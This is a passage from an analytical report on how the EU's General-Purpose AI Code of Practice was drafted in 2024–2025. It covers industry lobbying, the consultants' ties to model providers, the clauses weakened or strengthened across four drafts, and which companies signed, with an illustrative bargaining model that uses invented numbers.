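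The allegation is plausible but unproven. The Commission wanted companies to sign and would naturally have wanted to know whether they intended to. A record of who received which version, and when, would show whether the allegation is true.

### Reporters Without Borders leaves

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had signed the 2022 disinformation code alongside the platforms. It withdrew from drafting the AI code on 2 April 2025, three days after comments closed on the third draft. It cited "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

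Others had similar complaints but stayed. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that the code's minimum requirements might fall further if groups like theirs left. Both worries are reasonable. Because the chairs put no further draft out for general comment, Reporters Without Borders probably gave up little formal access by leaving when it did, but its departure also came too late to give it much bargaining power.

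### The consultants' ties to model providers

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that each had ties to companies the code would cover:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, after the drafting had begun.
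- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The AI Office's call describes their work as logistical and administrative, but its examples include "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before these were used in the drafting. This job is sensitive when hundreds of responses arrive at once, because a busy chair may read only the summary. Wavestone would not say which tasks it performed, and the other two firms did not answer the campaigners' questions.

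Nobody has shown that a consultant slanted a summary. Wavestone also had a possible interest in stricter rules, since it advised companies on complying with the AI Act and could get more of that work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that ties to model providers are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought they could still be a political problem. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

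The two campaign groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). In June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial interest in the rules, and that the Ombudsman had warned about such contracts in a 2020 case.

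No decision on the complaint appears to be public. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not mention it in the chapter on key inquiries. That chapter does describe an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards for AI, where a civil society organisation had also complained of unpublished minutes and unbalanced representation.

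### What the chairs said about weighing comments

In their letter introducing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) asked all participants for "constructive criticism" and did not single out providers. The European Commission reported that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as the technology changed. Later that month, in response to a critical letter from European lawmakers, Schaake told Fortune (2025) that the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further" as they drafted the final version.

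Two remarks at plenaries give some idea of how the chairs decided what to drop. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, a chair said they might drop a proposed duty to check datasets obtained from third parties, because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. The final code omits the duty. Stakeholders may have objected for opposite reasons, however, with rightsholders finding it too weak and companies finding it too strict. On 3 July, participants heard that provisions on public transparency had been removed because they had no legal basis in the AI Act. The writers' council and its co-signatories disputed that reading of the law.

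In both cases the stated reason was not pressure from companies. This may well be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check, because the chairs' statements don't show whether an objection carried more weight when it came from a company that might refuse to sign.

Peukert disclosed more than the AI Office's rules required. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records the date, place and subject of his meetings about the code, and the organisation or person he met. It doesn't include what anyone said, but it shows who he met outside the official sessions.

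### What the chairs' independence could protect

A chair with no stake in a model provider has no financial reason to write a weak commitment. Because such chairs did the drafting, companies also had to explain their objections to people who might know enough to reject them. Bengio, for example, already knew how neural networks are trained. Such expertise partly addresses the usual worry about co-regulation, that officials cannot tell when a firm exaggerates how hard a measure would be to implement. It helps less when the facts are private, such as how much a test costs a particular company.

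Even independent chairs who weighed arguments fairly could produce a lopsided text if they heard companies explain their problems in person over several months while other groups sent written comments. Their independence also didn't protect them from the Commission, which set the timetable, chose who attended which meeting and would judge the result. A chair who objected strongly to a change could resign in public, but the call gave chairs no formal way to insist on their own wording.

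In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that appointed chairs would again lead the drafting of the AI Office's next code, on making AI-generated content recognisable. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggested that the AI Office and the drafters first publish a report on what they had learned, including which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies. A simpler improvement would be to send out the minutes of each provider workshop before the deadline for comments, so that others could answer the companies' arguments in time for the next draft.

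## What was weakened in the AI code's drafts, and did providers cause it?

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the chairs weakened the AI code's provisions on discrimination, training datasets and publication, and strengthened others, such as the rules on reporting incidents. Model providers caused some of the cuts, according to the chairs. Critics most often mention the removal of illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies must always assess, but the evidence that providers caused this cut is weaker. Google and Microsoft had asked for it, but the chairs also had a reasonable legal argument for it.

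### The clauses in four versions

The chairs had about six weeks to write the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which they called "light in detail". Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) filled in much of the missing detail and included notes explaining some of the changes. The third draft had more of these notes but the final text had none, so outsiders know least about the last round of changes.

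Several of the clauses concern two provider documents, the Framework and the Model Report. The Framework is a provider's general policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Model Report describes the risks of one model, the safeguards against them and the provider's reasons for releasing the model.

| Clause | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
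| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Always a systemic risk | Always a systemic risk | Companies assess it only if they can foresee it and it is specific to advanced capabilities | Not one of the four named risks, but fundamental rights are among the wider types to consider |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances, test whether they are plausible, sample the data if necessary | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed opt-outs | None |
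| Outputs that infringe copyright | Reasonable measures; small firms exempt | Best efforts to prevent them; ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce repeated infringement; ban, except for open-source models | Technical safeguards; ban; open-source developers must alert users |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | For some risks, under certain conditions | For every risk the company identifies, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Still expected, with similar exceptions |
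| Publication | Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risks | Summaries, only where necessary |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Before release | By release | By release | By release in most cases |
| Serious incidents | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline; keep records for 12 months | First report within 2 to 15 days; keep records for 36 months | Fixed deadlines kept |

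The chairs made most of the cuts in the third draft (March). They had made several clauses stricter in the second (December), so the code seems to have lost more when the third draft is compared with the second than with the first (November). The clauses on datasets, for instance, are much weaker than in December but only somewhat weaker than in November.

### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

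Under the first draft, companies had to treat six dangers as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In December the chairs merged the automation of AI research into loss of control and kept discrimination on the list. Their examples of discrimination risks were models that make high-stakes decisions about many people, and models that pass their bias on to the products built with them.

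In March the drafters cut the mandatory list to four risks and moved discrimination to a second list, which also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and harm to the environment. A company must assess a risk on the second list only if it is reasonably foreseeable that the model will pose a systemic risk of that kind, and the risk is specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

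Suppose that thousands of employers use a new model to screen job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. Under the second draft, the model's provider would have had to assess the risk of this kind of discrimination. Under the third, the provider could leave that risk out if it concluded that AI models of all sizes show bias in hiring, and so the risk was not specific to the most capable ones.

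The first draft already divided risks into mandatory and optional ones, although Corporate Europe Observatory traces this division to the second draft. The first draft listed six risks, beyond which companies "may identify" others, such as large-scale surveillance. The second draft was stricter about these additional risks, because companies had to consider them even if they then set them aside.

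The chairs also narrowed the definition of manipulation risk. The November draft included large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media, and the December draft included election interference and distorted public debate. By March, the definition covered the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over several exchanges with a model, that could cause significant large-scale harm. The chairs moved risks to democratic processes and risks from false content to the second list.

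In a note on these changes, Oliver and colleagues said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious, but thought the AI Act's rules on AI systems, or laws such as the DSA and the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

This argument has a basis in the AI Act. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker software can discriminate in hiring. But the same definition lists harm to fundamental rights and mentions the models' reach. Employers may also trust an advanced model with decisions they would not give a weaker one, which would tie large-scale discrimination to the model's capabilities. The chairs seem to have found this persuasive at first. In the second draft, in December, they gave specificity to high-impact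 capabilities as their first consideration in choosing the mandatory risks, and they kept discrimination on the list.

The final text has the same four mandatory risks as the third draft. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text also covers wider types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and companies must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. A provider that identifies large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk must therefore develop scenarios for it, but the provider decides whether it is one.

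### Copyright checks on datasets

Developers gather some training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and get some from others. EU law lets them mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Websites often opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. A developer that gets a dataset from someone else may not know whether the collector respected these limits.

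Suppose a company wants to train a model on another firm's collection of a million scanned novels. Under the first draft, it would have made reasonable copyright checks before signing the contract. Under the second, it would have asked for assurances about the novels' copyright status and lawful access to them, and made reasonable efforts to check whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were inadequate, it would have examined a random sample of the novels.

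Under the third draft, the company would only have tried to check whether material taken from the internet came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, which would have told it almost nothing about scanned books. The final code includes no such check, although copyright law still applies to the novels.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Open Future, a non-profit, had warned that the third draft left many ways of collecting data outside the code, including downloading pirated books. It gives the example of LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model.

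The chairs described the March version of the copyright section as simpler and clearer. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) repeated this and added that the section still contained the "core measures". Simplification might explain why a clause became shorter, but not why companies no longer had to ask about copyright status.

Another possible explanation is lobbying by Google and Microsoft. In papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, the companies objected that the earlier copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance, which they said would "reverse the burden of proof". The March version removed most of what they had objected to. The final deletion is harder to attribute to them, because a chair had told participants that every category of stakeholder disliked the clause.

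### Infringing outputs and other copyright rules

The rules on outputs were weakened and then partly restored. A model can memorize some of its training material, such as a page from a novel, and reproduce it. Under the second draft, developers would make "best efforts" to prevent this, but under the third they would make only "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model repeatedly produced infringing output.

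The chairs added this softer promise but also kept a ban on infringing uses, although Corporate Europe Observatory gives the impression that the promise replaced the ban. Developers still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, but the chairs exempted open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In the final text, developers promise technical safeguards against infringing output, which is firmer than reasonable efforts. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that open-source developers must now alert users to the ban in their documentation, but still calls the measure "fairly slim".

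Other copyright clauses changed in both directions during the drafting:

- In December, developers would have published a summary of their copyright policy and the names of their crawlers. In March, the chairs only encouraged them to publish the summary, and asked for "reasonable measures" to help rightsholders learn about the crawlers.
- The chairs replaced part of a promise to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access with a flat promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers.
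- The first draft only encouraged companies to accept complaints from rightsholders. The second made this a commitment for larger firms, and the third extended it to small ones. But from March, complaints had to concern a breach of the code's copyright commitments, and no longer the unauthorised use of a particular work.

### Outside evaluation

A company that tests its own model has an interest in a reassuring result. The first draft therefore called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, but did not define "sufficient".

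Some participants wanted this clause to be stricter, while others wanted outside testing to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and feared that the clause would amount to a system of approval before release. In the second draft, the chairs kept the requirement but limited it to companies that couldn't show that their model posed no more risk than models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves.

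In March the chairs extended outside assessment to every systemic risk a company identified. They exempted models derived from one that had already passed through the code's process, and models at least as safe as another model that met certain conditions. They worried that a loose definition of similarity would create "a big loop-hole", so they wrote detailed tests of it. One required that a new model not score higher than the older one on benchmarks of the relevant capabilities. A model more capable than anything on the market could hardly meet that test.

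Providers also won some concessions in the third draft. The requirement would not start until 2 November 2025, and providers could turn down evaluators who refused to protect confidential information. A provider that searched properly but found no suitable evaluator could still release its model, although it had to treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

The chairs dropped the second draft's call for "non-restrictive access" for testing after release, but added a research programme with free credits. The programme would let researchers study some versions of a model without its usual safeguards.

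The requirement for outside evaluation is the clearest example of a clause that survived strong objections from the companies. The industry had a fair legal argument against it. Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", which could mean that internal testing is sometimes enough. The chairs read the same recital as support for requiring outside testing in some cases, and the final code kept that requirement.

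### What companies must publish

Under the first draft, companies would publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, but could redact details that would increase risks or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. In December the chairs let companies publish similar documents instead, such as model cards, which many developers already publish and which describe a model's abilities and limits. The chairs suggested a target of five days after the model's release.

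In March the chairs made publication conditional, requiring it only where it was "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". They wanted to "better align with the AI Act", which doesn't expressly require companies to publish these documents. They also said publication was already common in the industry. If so, that was also a reason to keep the original clause, since it would have required little change from most companies.

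The final text narrowed the duty to publish further, to summaries. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the change mainly affects outsiders. A researcher who suspects that a company tested its model poorly has less to examine if the company publishes only a few pages of conclusions, and nothing if it decides that publication isn't necessary.

### What grew stronger or survived

The chairs made the duty to report serious incidents much more precise. The November draft only required companies to report "without undue delay". The March draft gave a company two days to report that its model had contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The chairs also extended the period for keeping records from 12 months to 36, after stakeholders complained that a year was too short.

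The security requirements also became stricter. In the first draft, the chairs asked participants which standard to use for protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. In the third, they required companies to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced attackers below the level of a state. This corresponds to the third of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined.

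The basic structure also survived. The first commitment in the final Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is still to adopt a Framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out a risk by simpler means.

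The chairs weakened the whole code in March by removing all the key performance indicators in the second draft, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written procedures. They said that several were open to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the letter of a target without achieving its purpose, and that some participants had mistaken the indicators for compulsory requirements. Both problems are real, but the chairs could have rewritten the worst indicators and kept the rest. Without indicators, it is harder to tell whether a company has done enough.

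### What critics and companies said about the drafts

Civil society groups objected most to the third draft. In an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, they complained that the draft made measures against privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and other abuses of fundamental rights voluntary. They also opposed leaving these risks to businesses that build products on the models, because those businesses may know little about how the models were trained. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen expressing "great concern" about the same change.

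Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked what "foreseeable" would mean in practice, since providers would decide that themselves. This is a good objection, but providers had to record their choice of risks in the Model Report, so the AI Office could at least see and question it.

Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted a list of every copyrighted title used in training, because authors can't otherwise file complaints or check that companies respected their opt-outs. None of the drafts required such a list, so the difference between what authors wanted and what they got doesn't measure what companies removed.

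The companies thought the code demanded too much. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft told member states that its requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

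The claim that the code exceeded the law is strongest on datasets and publication. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a copyright policy but doesn't specify checks on other people's datasets. The claim is weaker on discrimination, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. A code that only repeated the Act would also be of little use to companies.

The trade association CCIA Europe still considered the final text too burdensome. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Both could be right, since a clear and detailed chapter can also be expensive to follow.

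### Changes that the chairs attributed to providers

The chairs' notes are the best public evidence of what companies achieved, because they come from the people who rewrote the clauses. In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs cited providers' concerns as a reason for several changes, including the limits on outside evaluation, which other participants' comments also shaped, and a clarification of how companies should estimate the computing power used in training. The clearest concessions were on publication and the timing of Model Reports.

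Providers had called publishing Model Reports too burdensome and said it went beyond the AI Act, so the chairs allowed model cards instead. The chairs also claimed to have eased the rules by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed that, so the concession was smaller than they claimed.

Under the first draft, companies would also send Model Reports to the AI Office before release. Providers worried that this would look like asking for permission, and the chairs moved the deadline to the moment of release. The chairs still encouraged companies to send reports two weeks early, but dropped that encouragement in the third draft. The AI Office lost the chance to read about a model's dangers before the public could use the model.

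In the third draft, the chairs also dropped the separate check on whether a company had followed its Framework. Many participants, "in particular providers", had complained that assessing their own Frameworks would create too much paperwork. The chairs kept a narrower version of the check for updates to Model Reports, and companies still had to review at least once a year whether the Framework itself was adequate.

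In these cases providers' objections were a cause of the change. Their influence wasn't improper for that reason alone, since consultation exists so that people can point out problems, and paperwork that doesn't reduce risk helps nobody. Providers also didn't always get their way, as the rules on outside evaluation show.

The notes are less useful when the chairs credit "stakeholders" without naming a group. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues counted 336 written responses to the second draft, from companies, academics, campaigners and others. A change the chairs attributed to "stakeholder feedback" could have come from any of these groups.

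### Did Google and Microsoft get discrimination off the list?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw papers in which Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The chairs made this change in the next draft, and the two campaign groups concluded that the "tech giants got their way".

The identical wording is good evidence that the companies worked from a common text. They may have written it together, or both may have copied it from a trade association. It does not show that the chairs read the request or were persuaded by it. The request could have reached the chairs through member states, which had received the companies' papers and whose representatives met the chairs in January 2025. The companies could also have made it directly at that month's provider workshop.

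Shared wording between the companies' papers and the chairs' draft would be stronger evidence. If the chairs had copied an unusual phrase from Google's paper, for example, it would be hard to deny that the paper had influenced them. The campaigners report that the chairs made the change the companies wanted, but not that the chairs used the companies' words.

The timing shows only that the request could have influenced the draft. Companies made many requests, and some would have matched the next draft even if the chairs had never seen them. Critics tend to remember the successful ones, but the chairs also kept compulsory outside testing after providers argued against it.

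The main alternative explanation is that the chairs wanted to stay within the AI Act. They had named alignment with the Act as a drafting principle in November, before either company could have responded to a draft. By December, the AI Office, which gave them legal advice, had doubts about the list of risks. In a box in the second draft, it suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for companies that signed the code and those that didn't. This comment was about the whole list, though, not discrimination in particular.

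The drafting principle also cannot explain the change by itself, because the chairs followed it in November and December and kept discrimination on the list both times. Their reading of the law changed in less than three months. Advice from the AI Office, an argument from a company or member state, or more time to think may have changed it.

Providers' objections probably contributed to the removal of discrimination from the list. They raised this exact point, they had direct access to the chairs, and the chairs acknowledged changing other clauses in response to their complaints. But the evidence doesn't show that the chairs would have kept it if Google and Microsoft had said nothing. The minutes of the January workshop, the written responses and the AI Office's legal advice could show who else made the argument, and when.

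### Pressure from governments and the Commission

Member states had several chances to influence the text. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs presented their work to a subgroup of the AI Board in November 2024 and to the full board in December. The lobbying papers show that companies saw governments as a useful way to reach the chairs, but not whether any government supported the request on discrimination or passed it on.

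The Commission's own priorities were also changing. By February 2025 it had given up on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law to help consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. At a summit in Paris that month, Virkkunen promised to apply the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way and said the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had publicly criticised the code a week earlier.

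These promises came a month before the third draft, so their timing fits the cuts well. The chairs needed the Commission to judge their code adequate, so they could see without being told that it would prefer a lighter text. Still, a general wish to reduce burdens doesn't explain why they removed discrimination in particular while tightening security and incident reporting.

The Commission's change of direction is also hard to separate from lobbying, because companies had been urging the Commission to reduce regulation. If their campaign helped to change its priorities, and those priorities affected the chairs, the companies influenced the code even if they persuaded none of the chairs.

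The US government also applied pressure. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. In the same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The warning and the threat came early enough to affect the third draft, but neither concerned discrimination or any other clause of the code.

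In late April, Bloomberg reported on a letter in which the US Mission to the EU called the code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The letter came more than six weeks after the third draft, so it can't have caused the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list or the March cuts to the copyright section, though critics sometimes treat it as part of the reason the code got weaker.

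The letter could have affected the final round, when the chairs deleted what remained of the dataset check and reduced publication to summaries. But in the same round they strengthened the rules on infringing outputs, which they would be unlikely to do if they were simply yielding to US pressure. The Commission did not grant the pause for general-purpose models either, and the Act's duties for their providers began to apply on 2 August 2025.

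## Which AI companies signed, and how did the option of refusing affect the text?

Most of the leading Western AI companies signed the AI code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission wanted these signatures but couldn't require them, so companies could bargain by threatening not to sign. The public evidence doesn't tie any particular cut to the text to such a threat, and Google signed even though it still objected to the text.

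### The signatories

The first list of signatories, which the Commission released on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews. By September 2026, the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it.

| Response | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus 14 others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
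| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

An earlier version of the European Commission's signatory page listed 28 full signatories. The Commission later removed eight small ones, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and added AI Studio Delta. It gave no reason on the page. The eight may have withdrawn, or they may have turned out not to provide general-purpose models.

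The disappearance of these small developers matters little, because the most demanding chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A small developer can sign the whole code and have no obligations under that chapter for now, so a signature from Google or OpenAI does more for safety than a dozen from small developers.

The absence of the big Chinese developers is harder to interpret than Meta's, because they may have refused or may never have seriously considered signing. The AI Act binds them either way if they place models on the EU market. Several release open models, which the Act exempts from part of Article 53 unless the models pose a systemic risk, so these developers may gain less from signing.

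xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. The Commission still listed it under its own name that September, with the same single chapter. No major developer is known to have joined or left since then, so by December 2026 the AI code had not had an exit comparable to Twitter's from the disinformation code.

### Why companies signed the whole code

The French company Mistral was the first leading developer to commit. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the text, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral signed although it was among the European companies that had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* notes. The Commission declined, so the code was probably the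 easiest way for Mistral to comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the code as close to what they already did. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tries to release advanced models safely, in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. It also used the announcement to promote its expansion in Europe, including data centres and education projects. Anthropic wrote that the code's safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published almost two years earlier. It wanted the code to stay flexible because companies were still working out how to assess some of the risks.

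OpenAI promised to sign only if the AI Board approved "the current version" of the code. If the member states had then asked for stricter wording, OpenAI could have refused to sign without breaking its promise.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 18 July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, a benefit that has little to do with the code's text.

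Google was more reserved than OpenAI or Anthropic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. It also wrote that the final version of the code "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals ...".

Companies write such announcements partly for customers and governments, so they leave out less flattering reasons, probably including the hope of gentler treatment. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

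### xAI's partial signature

In the post announcing its decision, xAI said it supported AI safety. But it called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would seriously harm innovation.

xAI therefore has to demonstrate by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It accepted the chapter on testing and securing its most powerful models, and turned down the two chapters that every other signatory accepted, including companies far smaller than xAI. The paperwork in those chapters can't have been beyond its means. Its objection to the copyright chapter was more likely one of principle, or a worry about what a commitment on training data might expose it to.

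### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, in a LinkedIn post by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Kaplan as writing that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and stunt companies that wanted to build on them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to a longer extract on TipRanks.

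The complaint about scope was stronger against the drafts than against the final text. By July the chairs had cut back the clauses with the weakest basis in the Act, deleting the checks on other people's datasets and reducing publication to summaries. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, since following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, but a company that refuses to sign faces even more uncertainty.

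Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as proof that its decision had little to do with the substance of the code. That is a bit too strong, since Meta had already seen two drafts and attacked the second in detail. The early refusal could also have been a negotiating tactic. But Meta didn't change its position after the chairs made large cuts in March, so either the cuts fell well short of what it wanted or its decision depended on something other than the text.

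Meta was still the notable non-signatory among leading Western labs in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

### The bargaining problem, with invented numbers

A company has a reason to sign only if following the code costs it no more than refusing. Refusing also costs money, because the AI Act still applies and the company must prove its compliance some other way. The numbers in this example are invented, and a unit could stand for a million euros.

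| If the firm refuses | Calculation | Most expensive code it would sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It proves compliance another way (14) and faces extra scrutiny (2) | 14 + 2 | 16 |
| The same, but refusing also brings a political benefit (3) | 14 + 2 − 3 | 13 |
| Common rules (20) bind every provider anyway | 20 | 20 |

A firm generally signs if following the code would cost it no more than refusing would, counting the costs of the alternative route and the extra scrutiny, minus the political benefit of refusing.

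Suppose the chairs' draft would cost a firm 15. The firm would sign unless it had a political reason to refuse, in which case it would stay out until the chairs cut the cost to 13. It can win that cut without persuading anyone that a clause is mistaken. It can also bluff, because the chairs don't know what the alternative route would really cost. A firm whose true limit is 16 may get the same cut by convincing the Commission that its limit is 13.

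How demanding the code can be also depends on how many signatures the Commission wants. If three firms will accept burdens of up to 13, 16 and 18, a code with a burden of 16 gets two signatures, and only a code with a burden of 13 or less gets all three. If the Commission insists on every firm signing, the most reluctant firm therefore determines how demanding the code can be. The Commission does better to give up on a firm like Meta if no useful code would fall within that firm's limit.

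Common rules change the calculation because refusing no longer gets the firm out of anything. It would pay 20 either way, so a code costing 20 can still win its signature, perhaps for the sake of goodwill. (If it would still gain 3 politically from refusing, its limit would be 17.)

Under Article 56, the Commission could write common rules if the code was late or inadequate, but not simply because a company refused to sign an adequate code. The threat of common rules therefore gave providers as a group a reason not to wreck the drafting, but gave Meta much less reason to sign the finished code.

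### Where the real cases differ

This calculation assumes that a firm knows all the costs and can measure them on one scale. It also assumes that the firm decides alone, accepts or rejects the code as a whole, and keeps its promises. The companies' actual choices did not fit most of these assumptions.

xAI did not treat the code as a whole. Because it could sign by chapter, it could reject the copyright rules and keep the safety ones. This probably reduced the companies' leverage over safety, since the chairs of the safety groups had less reason to fear losing a signature over copyright.

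The cost of complying without signing also depends on the code. Nemitz and Oueslati write that a company outside the code must show that its measures are equally effective. The Act requires only "adequate" means, but officials would naturally compare a company's own method with the code they had already approved. A stricter code may therefore make refusing more expensive too, which would raise the most a firm would accept as the cost of signing. If the chairs added a clause that raised the cost of both signing and refusing by 2, they would lose no signatories.

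In July 2025 nobody knew how much work it would take to comply with the AI Act without signing the code, because no company had tried it. The work needed to follow the code varied widely between companies. A developer that already published a safety framework had less to change than one without a framework, which helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed readily.

Companies also watched one another. When Google announced that it would sign, it wrote that it would join several others, "including U.S. model providers". Each new signature made the remaining refusals more conspicuous, and a company that refuses alone can expect more attention from regulators than if nine others had also refused.

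For most American companies, any political benefit of refusing seems to have been too small to outweigh the advantages of the code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some companies used non-signing to signal support for the US government, which opposed EU digital rules. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. Yet Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed. The political benefit may have mattered more to Meta, but Kaplan's stated reasons for refusing concern the text and Europe's economy, and nothing public shows how much politics counted.

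### Did the threat of refusal weaken the text?

Google, which had lobbied for changes, said the final text came closer than the first version to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals. This suggests that Google preferred the final text, but it doesn't show whether the chairs made the changes because they found Google's arguments convincing or because they feared the company would not sign.

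The chairs kept outside evaluation in the code despite the providers' objections, and the leading developers still signed. Google signed while complaining about copyright, approvals and trade secrets. Those clauses together were evidently not enough to stop it from signing, and it might have accepted a much stricter code.

Some of the concessions may therefore have been unnecessary for winning signatures. The most likely example is the concession on publication, since the chairs had described publication as already common in the industry. Nobody can test this now, because a signature shows only that a firm preferred the final code to the alternative, not how much stricter the code could have been.

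### Signatures as a measure of success

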